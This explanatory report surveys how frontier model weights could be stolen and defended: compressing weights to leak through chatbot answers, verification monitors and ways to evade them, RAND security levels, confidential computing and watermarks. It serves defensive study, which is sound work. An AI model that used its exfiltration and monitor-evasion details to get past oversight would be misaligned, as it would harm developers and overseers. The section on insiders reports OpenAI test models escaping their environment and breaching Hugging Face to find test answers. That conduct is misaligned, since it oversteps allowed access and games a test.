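The service's other products change the result even more. The table applies the formula to the four kinds of user that Brown and colleagues describe.

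| What each user receives per day | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 of the size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

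One image a day multiplies the traffic by 51, so it helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. But the lower three rows apply only if the captured server can send the images, speech and video itself. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines that pass only text to the systems that make pictures and sound. A thief who captured one of those separate machines would be limited to the text traffic in the first row.

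The number of accounts is the least convincing assumption. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, and Anthropic detected the activity. With 24,000 accounts a day, the compressed text-only theft would take more than four years and have about a 21% chance of success.

The chance of detection is also a guess. At 0.1% a day, an operator would need 1,000 days on average to notice a continuing theft. At 1% a day, the thief's chance of success falls from 83% to 15%. The formula also gives a thief with 200,000 accounts the same daily chance of detection as one with 200, a weakness Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting the outcome of a real theft.

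### Why a thief can compress further than an operator

An operator who quantizes a model wants the smaller version to answer well and quickly as soon as it is loaded, but a thief can accept a copy that doesn't work at all at first if further training offline will repair it.

Rounding weights individually takes at least one bit per weight. Brown and colleagues instead compress them in groups. Their software finds a limited set of typical groups, numbers them, and replaces each real group with the number of its closest match. If each group has eight weights and the set has 256 entries, one 8-bit number represents eight weights, or one bit per weight. The software then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. To restore the model, it looks up each group, rebuilds the full-size matrices and trains them further. This training can change the weights freely because the restored model doesn't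 have to be compressed again.

The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight and repaired it with 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion that Alibaba had used. On the MMLU general-knowledge test it scored 54.9%, compared with 56.5% for the original. A copy compressed to the same size with a leading method designed for running models scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, so the knowledge in the repaired model must have come from the compressed copy.

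Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The repaired model was also more damaged than its MMLU score suggests. Its average error in predicting web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

The 188-day estimate assumes harsher compression, to half a bit per weight. The nearest test compressed the model to 0.58 bits per weight. After repair, it scored 48.4% and kept about three quarters of the original's lead over guessing. A thief who wanted the better copy, at 1.15 bits, would need 431 days for the text-only theft and would succeed 65% of the time. Compression still helps the thief greatly, since the uncompressed theft had almost no chance of success.

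It is unclear how these results would carry over to a leading model. An earlier version of the work, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, put the limit at 16-fold, but the 2026 paper gives a range of 16 to 100. The 2026 paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. At that size, its 70 billion weights would fit in 875 MB. This suggestion rests only on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. Brown and colleagues lacked the computing resources to evaluate the Llama models fully.

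A small difference in the weights does not guarantee a working model, and 0.1 bits per weight is very little information. If the weights were independent random numbers following a bell curve, then by information theory, 0.1 bits per weight could remove at most 13% of the squared error that comes from replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have more structure, so the claim could still be true, but it needs to be tested on a repaired model.

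The only larger model repaired, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on MMLU at about 1.5 bits per weight. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of the small model's amount, so the drop doesn't show that larger models are harder to steal.

Repair could also be expensive. Full fine-tuning of a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take about 540 80 GB GPUs by the rules of thumb given earlier. Low-rank fine-tuning would need fewer, though Brown and colleagues did not report trying it. The thief would also have to run the compression on the operator's machines, where the extra work might attract attention. The formula does not account for this risk.

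### Attempts to slow the thief

An operator could try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this on another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by adding a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the rows of a matrix varied together, because compression can exploit that repetition. After 100 million tokens, the weights were 3 to 10% harder to compress. If that means 3 to 10% more bits to send, the 188-day theft would take between 193 and 206 days, so the defence would make little difference.

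They also tested a defence proposed in 2023 by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which the operator keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. This is possible because some calculations depend only on the product of two matrices. With single numbers, 3 × 4 and 6 × 2 both make 12, so a server could switch from the first pair to the second without affecting any answer. A thief who took the 3 before the switch and the 2 after it would get 6 instead of 12. The real defence does the same with a matrix and its inverse.

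A thief on the server can also calculate the product, which stays the same after every switch, and use it to convert each version of the weights to a standard form. Brown and colleagues tested part of this attack on one layer and recovered its performance in tens of training steps. Relearning all the layers at once was much harder, so they did not demonstrate that a whole model can be recovered with little compute. Adding noise to the weights obstructed the conversion but lowered MMLU performance by 6%, and they expect a capable thief to filter the noise out. They had more confidence in a hidden signature, which identifies a stolen copy afterwards but does not slow the theft.

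Tighter egress limits act on the traffic instead of the weights, but a popular service needs a high limit. In the text-only example, 100 million users receive a total of 3 TB of text a day, nearly the size of the uncompressed model. A cap that allows this traffic can stop a thief from copying the model in 48 minutes, but a thief who controlled enough of the permitted traffic could still copy it more slowly.

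An operator can compress the answers too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, gave the sender and the receiver the same language model, so they could use very short codes for text that the model could predict well. With small LoRA add-ons for particular subjects, this reduced real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size as tokens, half the size reached without the add-ons. In the text-only example, this would cut the day's traffic to very roughly 100 GB, but a copy of the model at half a bit per weight is only 112.5 GB.

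The same paper proposes a much stricter limit for the most capable models. Such a model would answer ten yes-or-no questions from a smaller model, which would then write the reply to the customer. Only ten bits would leave the protected machines each time. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, the small model solved between 7% and 72% after this exchange, depending on the test.

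Most of the benefit seems to have come from making the small model check its work. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model went from a wrong answer to a right one on 23% with the large model's answers and on 19% when it answered its own questions. The large model could also see the correct solutions, which it would not have in real use. The idea is interesting for a model too dangerous to expose in any other way, but it would be a poor substitute for ordinary access.

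### Checking answers by recomputing them

An operator that cannot make outgoing traffic small enough can check whether it is genuine model output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate server that recomputes a sample of the answers and flags any that the model would not have produced.

A chatbot chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a seed, as it did in NovelAI's image generator. A second run with the same seed and settings should therefore choose the same tokens. If an intruder changes tokens to carry stolen data, the recomputed answer will differ from the one the customer received.

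Honest answers also sometimes differ, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different GPUs, or the same GPU when it is busier, may add numbers in a different order. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found such uncertainty at only about 2% of positions.

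The system works in four steps:

1. A trusted log records every prompt and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
2. The checking server picks answers from the log at random.
3. It calculates how likely each token would be if only rounding differences were at work.
4. It flags tokens that are too unlikely, and the security team looks for patterns.

The checker reads the prompt and the finished answer together and calculates in one pass what the model would have chosen at every position. This is usually at least three times as efficient as generating the answer again. The checker judges each token based on the preceding text that the customer received, so one harmless difference does not make the rest of the answer look wrong.

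Checking a random sample of answers can be enough to find tampering. If an intruder has altered 1% of all answers, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The sample size needed does not grow with the total number of answers, so an operator with billions of them needs to check only a tiny fraction.

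Checking also helps detect ordinary faults. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same method to check whether a provider is running the wrong model, the wrong settings or a more heavily quantized version than it promised. An operator could therefore justify the checking system even if nobody tried to steal its weights.

### How much the check slows a theft

Rinberg and colleagues counted how many different tokens the checker would accept at each position. A position where it would accept *k* tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of stolen information, so a position where it would accept only one can carry none. The total across all positions limits how much an intruder could hide, whatever method they used.

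They tested four open-weight models on 500 real prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was under 0.5% of the information that the same number of freely chosen tokens could carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long.

The paper gives two different rates for false positives, the honest tokens that the checker wrongly flags. The rate is below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, but 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in the list of contributions. The charts show this rate in per cent, so 0.01% is probably correct and the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a wrongly flagged token, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

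The units of traffic also need correcting. The paper says that with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take about one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 GB, so the theft would take eight days without the check. One day is correct if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes, which matches the 1 TB a day that the paper assumes elsewhere.

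The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can use every token freely. Such a thief would send customers gibberish, and somebody would soon notice. The thief in Brown and colleagues' calculation is more careful, so the check would slow them by a smaller factor.

A token from Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 can hold about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.086 bits. If an account received ten pages of text a day, or about 6,700 tokens, that text could carry at most about 570 bits of stolen data, compared with 24,000 bits in the original calculation. The theft would therefore take about 42 times as long, or about 21 years instead of 188 days, and its chance of success would fall from 83% to 0.04%.

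The estimate also depends on who writes the prompts. Rinberg and colleagues used ordinary conversations, but a thief with fake accounts can choose the prompts that help most. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that chosen prompts reduced the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold on six models. Chosen prompts are the more realistic case for the theft Brown and colleagues describe, and they would cut the 21 years to between 6 and 13, with a chance of success between 1% and 9%.

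### From flagged tokens to a reliable alarm

An operator also has to decide how many flags justify an alarm, which Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first token in the checker's most serious category. Across 250 honest answers, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of simulated runs on each of the four models tested. At 300 tokens each, 250 answers contain 75,000 tokens, so even a 0.01% error rate would produce seven or eight false flags.

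The rule also missed every simulated theft by an intruder who did not know the seeds. This was a harsh test of the original proposal, because the rule ignored the checker's milder "suspicious" flags, which an operator could have counted. Still, the result shows that scoring individual tokens well is not yet enough for a usable alarm. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from the method's own developers.

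Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that adds up weak evidence from many answers. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the server is dishonest. After each answer, the monitor multiplies its total by

1 + λ(A − *q*)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a certain kind of mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 2. A mismatch multiplies the total by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest and mismatches occur 10% of the time, the average multiplier is

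0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the gambler has no way to profit on average. The chance that the total will ever reach 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for mistakes in estimating *q* doubles this to 1%. If the server is dishonest, mismatches become more common and the total can grow quickly. Six in a row would take it from 1 to 482.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every simulated theft by an intruder who did not know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seeds was harder to catch. The monitor detected every such theft that leaked 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but none within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest answers from that model varied more. A longer run might have caught some of them. At 0.030 bits per token, the text-only theft in the earlier calculation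 would take about 60 years.

### What the thief and the defender must be able to do

Both papers concern an intruder who has captured a server and can send stolen data out only through its answers. Brown and colleagues exclude anyone who could carry the weights out on a USB drive, and they do not consider hardware that protects the weights from a captured server. They assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so they count a theft as failed if the operator interrupts it.

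Rinberg and colleagues' defence depends on keeping several parts of the system out of the intruder's control. The log must be complete, and the intruder must not be able to rewrite it, choose the seeds or know in advance which answers will be checked. Every outgoing message must correspond to a customer's request. The checking server must be trustworthy, and it needs its own copy of the weights, which gives a thief another target. That server is easier to protect than one that handles customers' requests, because it can work slowly and only has to send out verdicts. The operator could even keep it almost entirely offline.

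The defence can also be too slow. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an intruder who captures 10,000 servers and takes a different 1/10,000 of the model from each. The theft could be over before anyone had read the first alarm. The operator could prevent this by holding back every answer until the checker approves it, but the operator would then have to check all the traffic, and customers would wait longer.

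The check does not detect distillation, because a distiller collects answers that the model did produce. It also does not cover signals in the timing of answers, stolen hardware, or copies on developers' machines and in backups. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief might copy an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then need to steal only the key from the main system. At the 0.030 bits per token that escaped the monitor on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a typical 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens to leak, or a few dozen answers. An egress limit protects weights because they are so large, so it gives almost no protection to a key.

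## Protecting weights in data centres, on rented servers and on phones

A limit on outgoing data blocks only one way to steal a model's weights. A thief could also bribe an engineer, tamper with a supplier's software or find a forgotten backup. RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, compiled a list of these methods that Anthropic and others use as a reference. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. The list includes only methods that had worked in a real attack on some computer system or that several experts vouched for.

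### 38 routes and five classes of attacker

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw that the company has not fixed |
| Misusing real credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Breaking the access-control system | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in the login software |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
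| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Imitating the model from its outputs |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into the data centre, or seizing it by military force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Strong protection against one kind of attack does nothing against the others. A company with excellent passwords can still lose its model to a corrupt technician. Some of the tools attackers use are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

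The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, with a higher score meaning a single operation was more likely to succeed. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed widely about states, physical access, suppliers and spies. RAND suspects that the scores understate the threat, because the public never hears about most of the advanced attacks.

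RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A system at each level should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take an easy opportunity.
3. Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and the company's own staff.
4. Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year.
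5. The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

### What levels 3 to 5 require

At level 3, the company keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines reserved for them. Employees use the model through software that makes the files hard to copy, which is practical because few jobs require reading the raw numbers. The company watches for suspicious behaviour by its own staff and hires elite outsiders to attack its systems. It also sets up honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. It has to check its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

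At level 4, the company assumes that any ordinary software may contain a flaw known only to the attacker, so it builds its most important limits into hardware, including a cap on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Nobody may bring a phone or other device near those machines. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and gives its security team the authority to overrule other departments on security.

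At level 5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Everyone who works near them has a supervisor present, and engineers may not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. Every calculation the model runs has to take the same time, because differences in timing can reveal something about the numbers involved. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

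Higher levels also require more independent layers of security: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer stops nine attempts in ten and the layers are independent, one attempt in 100 gets through two layers, one in 10,000 gets through four and one in 100 million gets through eight. Real layers are less independent, because one corrupt administrator or one faulty chip might defeat several at once.

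### What developers promise

Leading AI companies do not usually announce which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk on 30 May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, that a few might have begun work on level 4, and that others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads an industry group of about 40 people that is trying to make level 5 possible, and probably knows more than most outsiders. But this was a personal estimate, and companies have had time to improve their security since then. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which RAND rules out from level 2 upwards.

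Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, promises to maintain or improve the company's existing ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation alone. For models that could automate such research, it promises "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats.

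This is a weaker commitment than before. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic previously promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That argument is reasonable for decisions about whether to train a model, but less convincing for protecting weights, because good security at one company makes its model harder to steal whatever its rivals do. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

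OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists more specific measures for unreleased models. The company encrypts the weights, requires more than one person to approve access and keeps detailed logs. It screens its staff, limits how quickly they can draw on the model through internal tools and restricts outgoing traffic by default. Internal and external testers try to break these controls. Many of the measures resemble RAND's level 3, but OpenAI does not name a level. It is also unclear from a phrase such as "multi-party approval" how many people can reach the weights.

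In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but sets no minimum level of protection. The EU code lets companies specify which attackers they intend to keep out, though these must include insiders and outside criminals. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

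Outsiders have few ways to check any of these promises. Gekker and colleagues found that regulators and companies lacked agreed methods for auditing AI security, and that no commercial testing service could fully imitate a well-resourced state. They suggest that governments test the companies' systems by attacking them, using what their intelligence agencies know about real adversaries. Three of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing, so they have an interest in the recommendation. It is still sensible, because a company's description of its own security measures is weak evidence that they work. Another possible model is the US nuclear industry, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at every operating reactor site.

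### Insiders, human and artificial

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. In the best-known prosecution, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files to a personal account while he was involved with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them in data centres, and the case did not involve model weights.

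The techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper can be easier to steal than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these techniques and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. An employee can give away an important idea in a conversation, at a conference or by leaving a screen visible.

Stolen techniques can save a rival a great deal of computing. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Two years at that rate is three halvings, so a rival two years behind who stole all the missing techniques could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing. The rival would still have to train a model, which stealing the weights would avoid.

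A company's insiders also include people it does not employ. Mistral's Miqu leaked through a customer's employee, over whom Mistral had no direct authority.

An intruder can also be an AI model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to the test, but a model with the same skills could look for weights. A model that a company uses for its own research is already inside many of the defences and may have permission to read code or run jobs. Thiergart therefore recommends treating AI systems as a new type of insider, but doubts that any containment could hold a superhuman system indefinitely.

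eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening its test environments, network access and permissions in response to its models' behaviour. The company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

### Models inside phone apps

A company that puts a model in a phone app gives a copy to everyone who installs it. The app can then work without an internet connection and keep private photographs on the phone. But to run the model, the app has to decrypt it on a phone the company doesn't own.

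In 2021 Zhichuang Sun and colleagues published *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a study of 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that contained machine-learning models, 41% did not protect them at all. When the researchers tested apps that did use protection, they extracted models from 66% of them with fairly simple tools. If both figures hold for apps in general, the share with extractable models is

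0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80

or about four in five. *DeMistify*, a 2024 study by Pengcheng Ren and colleagues, got a similar result with an automated tool. The tool managed to run the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%, outside their developers' control.

Many of the models in the earlier study were small and did one job, such as recognising a face or reading a bank card, but the theft of one can still be serious. A bank might use a model to tell a live face from a photograph, and a fraudster with a copy could practise deceiving it in private for as long as necessary. Developers can make extraction slower, but they should not put a model in an app if its theft would be unacceptable.

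### Why rented servers are hard to protect

An operator that rents servers has a similar problem, because the cloud company controls the building and the hardware. Other customers may also have machines on the same network. The operator can keep the weights encrypted on disk and while they move between machines, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model.

Suppose encryption turns a weight of 0.12 into a meaningless string of characters. To run the model, the processor has to multiply the weight by an input, and multiplying the encrypted version gives nonsense. Methods exist for calculating directly on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for a large language model.

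Confidential computing protects the weights during this vulnerable stage. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that other programs and even the server's administrator should not be able to read. In a typical arrangement, the operator releases the weights only after checking what is inside:

1. The operator sends the encrypted weights to the rented server.
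2. The server's processor starts the sealed area and calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in it.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that is unique to genuine chips of its type.
4. The operator checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends the key that unlocks the weights.
5. The software in the sealed area decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Steps 2 to 4 are called attestation. A customer can use the same process to check that nobody at the AI company can read confidential prompts, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt it.

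In 2024 the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step for protecting weights, but it was not ready for everyday use. Gekker and colleagues reported that by 2026 Microsoft was working on such systems with OpenAI and Amazon was working on them with Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specified confidential computing for its highest-risk models. A substantial gap remained between demonstrations and working products, and the industry lacked a common way to check attestations from different manufacturers' chips.

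Jain and colleagues put the delay added by this protection at about 10–20%, which they say discourages companies whose customers expect quick answers. Nvidia's version also leaves the weights unencrypted in a GPU's main memory, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. It controls which programs can read that memory, but someone with physical access to the GPU might bypass those controls. A large model may also run on many machines at once, so a single machine without the protection can expose part of the model.

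Researchers demonstrated several physical attacks on confidential computing in 2025. In October, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers using equipment costing less than $1,000. In some cases, the keys from Intel machines included attestation keys, which let an attacker forge the signature in step 3 and make an unprotected server look protected. The team showed that this could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's GPUs.

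These attacks require physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Confidential computing is still useful against remote hackers and prying administrators, but an operator that bought it because a cloud company controls the building still has to trust that company's guards and technicians.

### Scrambling the memory or sealing the hardware

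Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to break up the orderly blocks of weights that help a thief reassemble a model from stolen memory. It loads the layers in a random order and scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2 MB pieces. The serving software keeps a map of where each piece is, so the model works as before. CloakLM also sends harmless traffic over the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server, leaving less room for a thief to copy data.

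The researchers tested CloakLM by attacking their own servers. Without it, they copied a GPU's memory and rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. A 64 MB section has 32 pieces, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, too many to try one by one.

CloakLM did not measurably slow the models once they were running. The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds to that of a model with 30 billion, and scattering the pieces took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Scattering the pieces again while the model ran had little effect on speed if the software did it no more than once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps.

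The test favoured CloakLM because the simulated thief, who knew the model's architecture, could only guess the order of the pieces. The weights were still readable, so a more sophisticated thief might look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together. If the model were a fine-tuned version of a published one, the thief could probably match each piece to the public original. Jain and colleagues did not test these methods.

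The extra traffic is a weaker defence than the scattering. It increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which would hardly discourage a thief who had already got that far. CloakLM also does not protect against an intruder who controls the server's operating system and can read the map. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy.

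A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations that use them. Banks and other companies already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never reveal it. A secure weight module would likewise accept a prompt and return an answer, with no command for reading the weights. It would have no operating system for an intruder to attack and would be able to detect tampering.

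A module for weights would be much harder to build than one for keys, which does relatively simple calculations. Gekker and colleagues point out that a weight module would need the equivalent of a full GPU inside its tamper-resistant case. By the memory estimates given earlier, a model with a trillion weights needs eight 80 GB GPUs even at 4 bits per weight, so the largest models would need several linked modules, and the links would need protection too. Specialist companies estimate that tamper resistance good enough to withstand a leading state would take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years away.

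| Protection | Reported slowdown | Main weakness | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | About 10–20% | Physical attacks, and machines outside the protected area | On sale, but not yet routine for large models |
| CloakLM | None measurable once the model has loaded | An intruder who controls the server | Research software |
| Secure weight module | Target of less than 10% | Customers can still imitate the model from its answers | Proposal |

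The figure for the secure weight module is a design goal, because nobody has built one to test. A module would make faults harder to diagnose, because engineers could not look inside while the model was running. It would also not stop distillation, since the model would still have to answer questions.

### Costs and objections

Tight security slows research. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Software that lets researchers work with a model without copying it would ease this disagreement but not remove it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and research to be worse for research ideas than for weights, because protecting ideas at the highest security levels could mean restricting whom researchers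 talk to and where they travel.

Government security methods do not fit AI companies well. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow and says that many important technical staff are not American citizens. Dividing information into sealed compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. Few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. It is also unclear whether a company could serve customers at all at level 5. If it could not, level 5 would suit only models kept for internal use, which would earn no direct revenue to pay for the security.

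Stronger protection can also concentrate power, because whoever holds the keys to a secure module decides who may use the model inside it. In existing confidential computing, the hardware manufacturer manages the attestation keys by default, and Gekker and colleagues warn that the choice of who manages them for secure modules would have significant policy implications. To address a related danger, Anthropic recommends that companies with the most capable models have controls strong enough to stop even their chief executives from bypassing the rules on use.

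Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the July breach as evidence that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in this view. His objection to secrecy is much weaker against a company that keeps its weights secret but lets outsiders test the model and inspect its security.

It is also doubtful that any company can keep out a determined state. Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A state can use the same hacking tool against many targets, so a flaw that cost $500,000 to find may cost very little to exploit again. A company is in an even worse position if its own government is willing to break in or send agents.

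The case for level 3 does not depend on settling this argument, because level 3 is meant to stop criminals, industrial spies and disloyal staff. Level 5 is harder to justify. It would cost the most to stop the attackers most likely to succeed anyway, and a stolen model's lead over free alternatives might last only several months. Thiergart replies that companies can at least make an attack much more expensive, and that sabotage is a danger as well as theft. If rival countries had equally good models, each would have a strong reason to sabotage the other's, and many measures that keep thieves away from the weights also make the weights harder to tamper with.

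## Showing that one model was made from another

An operator whose model weights have been copied may later find a suspiciously similar model and want to prove that it was made from the copy. The two main ways to do this are to look in that model for a weight watermark or a fingerprint. A weight watermark is a hidden signature that the operator puts in the weights before anyone copies them. A fingerprint is a set of features that the original model acquired naturally in training.

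A watermark can carry a message, such as a date or a customer's number, but it only helps if it was added before the weights left the developer's control. Fingerprints work on any model, including those published years ago, but they only measure resemblance, so someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough to conclude that one model was made from another.

### What the accuser needs to see

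The operator needs the suspect's weights to read a weight watermark. Most fingerprints need them too, either to compare the weights directly or to record the model's internal activity as it processes a text. *EverTracer* (2025), which proposes its own fingerprint, calls this requirement unrealistic when the suspect only sells access to a hosted model.

Some methods need only the model's answers. The operator can train its model in advance to give a secret reply to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspect model. ProFlingo instead searches for strange prompts that make a model and its descendants give a distinctive answer. *EverTracer* notes that such prompts look unnatural and often fail after small changes to the input, so a suspicious host could filter or reword them. A thief who keeps the files on a private server is therefore much harder to expose than one who publishes them,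 unless a court orders an inspection.

### A signature spread over one layer

Brown and colleagues, who showed how compression could speed up a theft, also tested a watermark for tracing the stolen copy. The watermark holds a 128-bit message recording a time and place, such as the data centre or server the copy came from.

The software hides each bit by making tiny changes to many randomly chosen weights in one layer. The size of each change is

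6σ / √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, a measure of how widely they are spread, and R is the number of weights chosen. Suppose 10,000 weights carry one bit. The operator moves each of them by 0.06σ, up or down according to a secret pattern. To read the bit, the operator reverses the sign of every weight that the pattern moved down and adds up all 10,000. The changes now point the same way and contribute 10,000 × 0.06σ = 600σ. The original values have no connection with the pattern, so they mostly cancel out and typically leave about √10,000 × σ = 100σ. The signal is six times as large as the noise, although no single weight looks unusual.

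Fine-tuning also changes the weights and could corrupt the message. Brown and colleagues used one batch of text to estimate the direction in which training would change the layer's weights, then chose changes at right angles to it. They also added extra bits that let a decoder correct errors. The process took 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU once the weights and text were in memory. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the full message.

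An operator has little to lose by marking a model's weights, but the test was mild. The Vicuna team fine-tuned a later version of its chatbot on about 370 million tokens, 300 times as many as the test used. In Brown and colleagues' own scenario, the thief would compress the weights severely and then repair them with a billion tokens of training. The researchers also marked only one layer and assumed that other layers would behave similarly.

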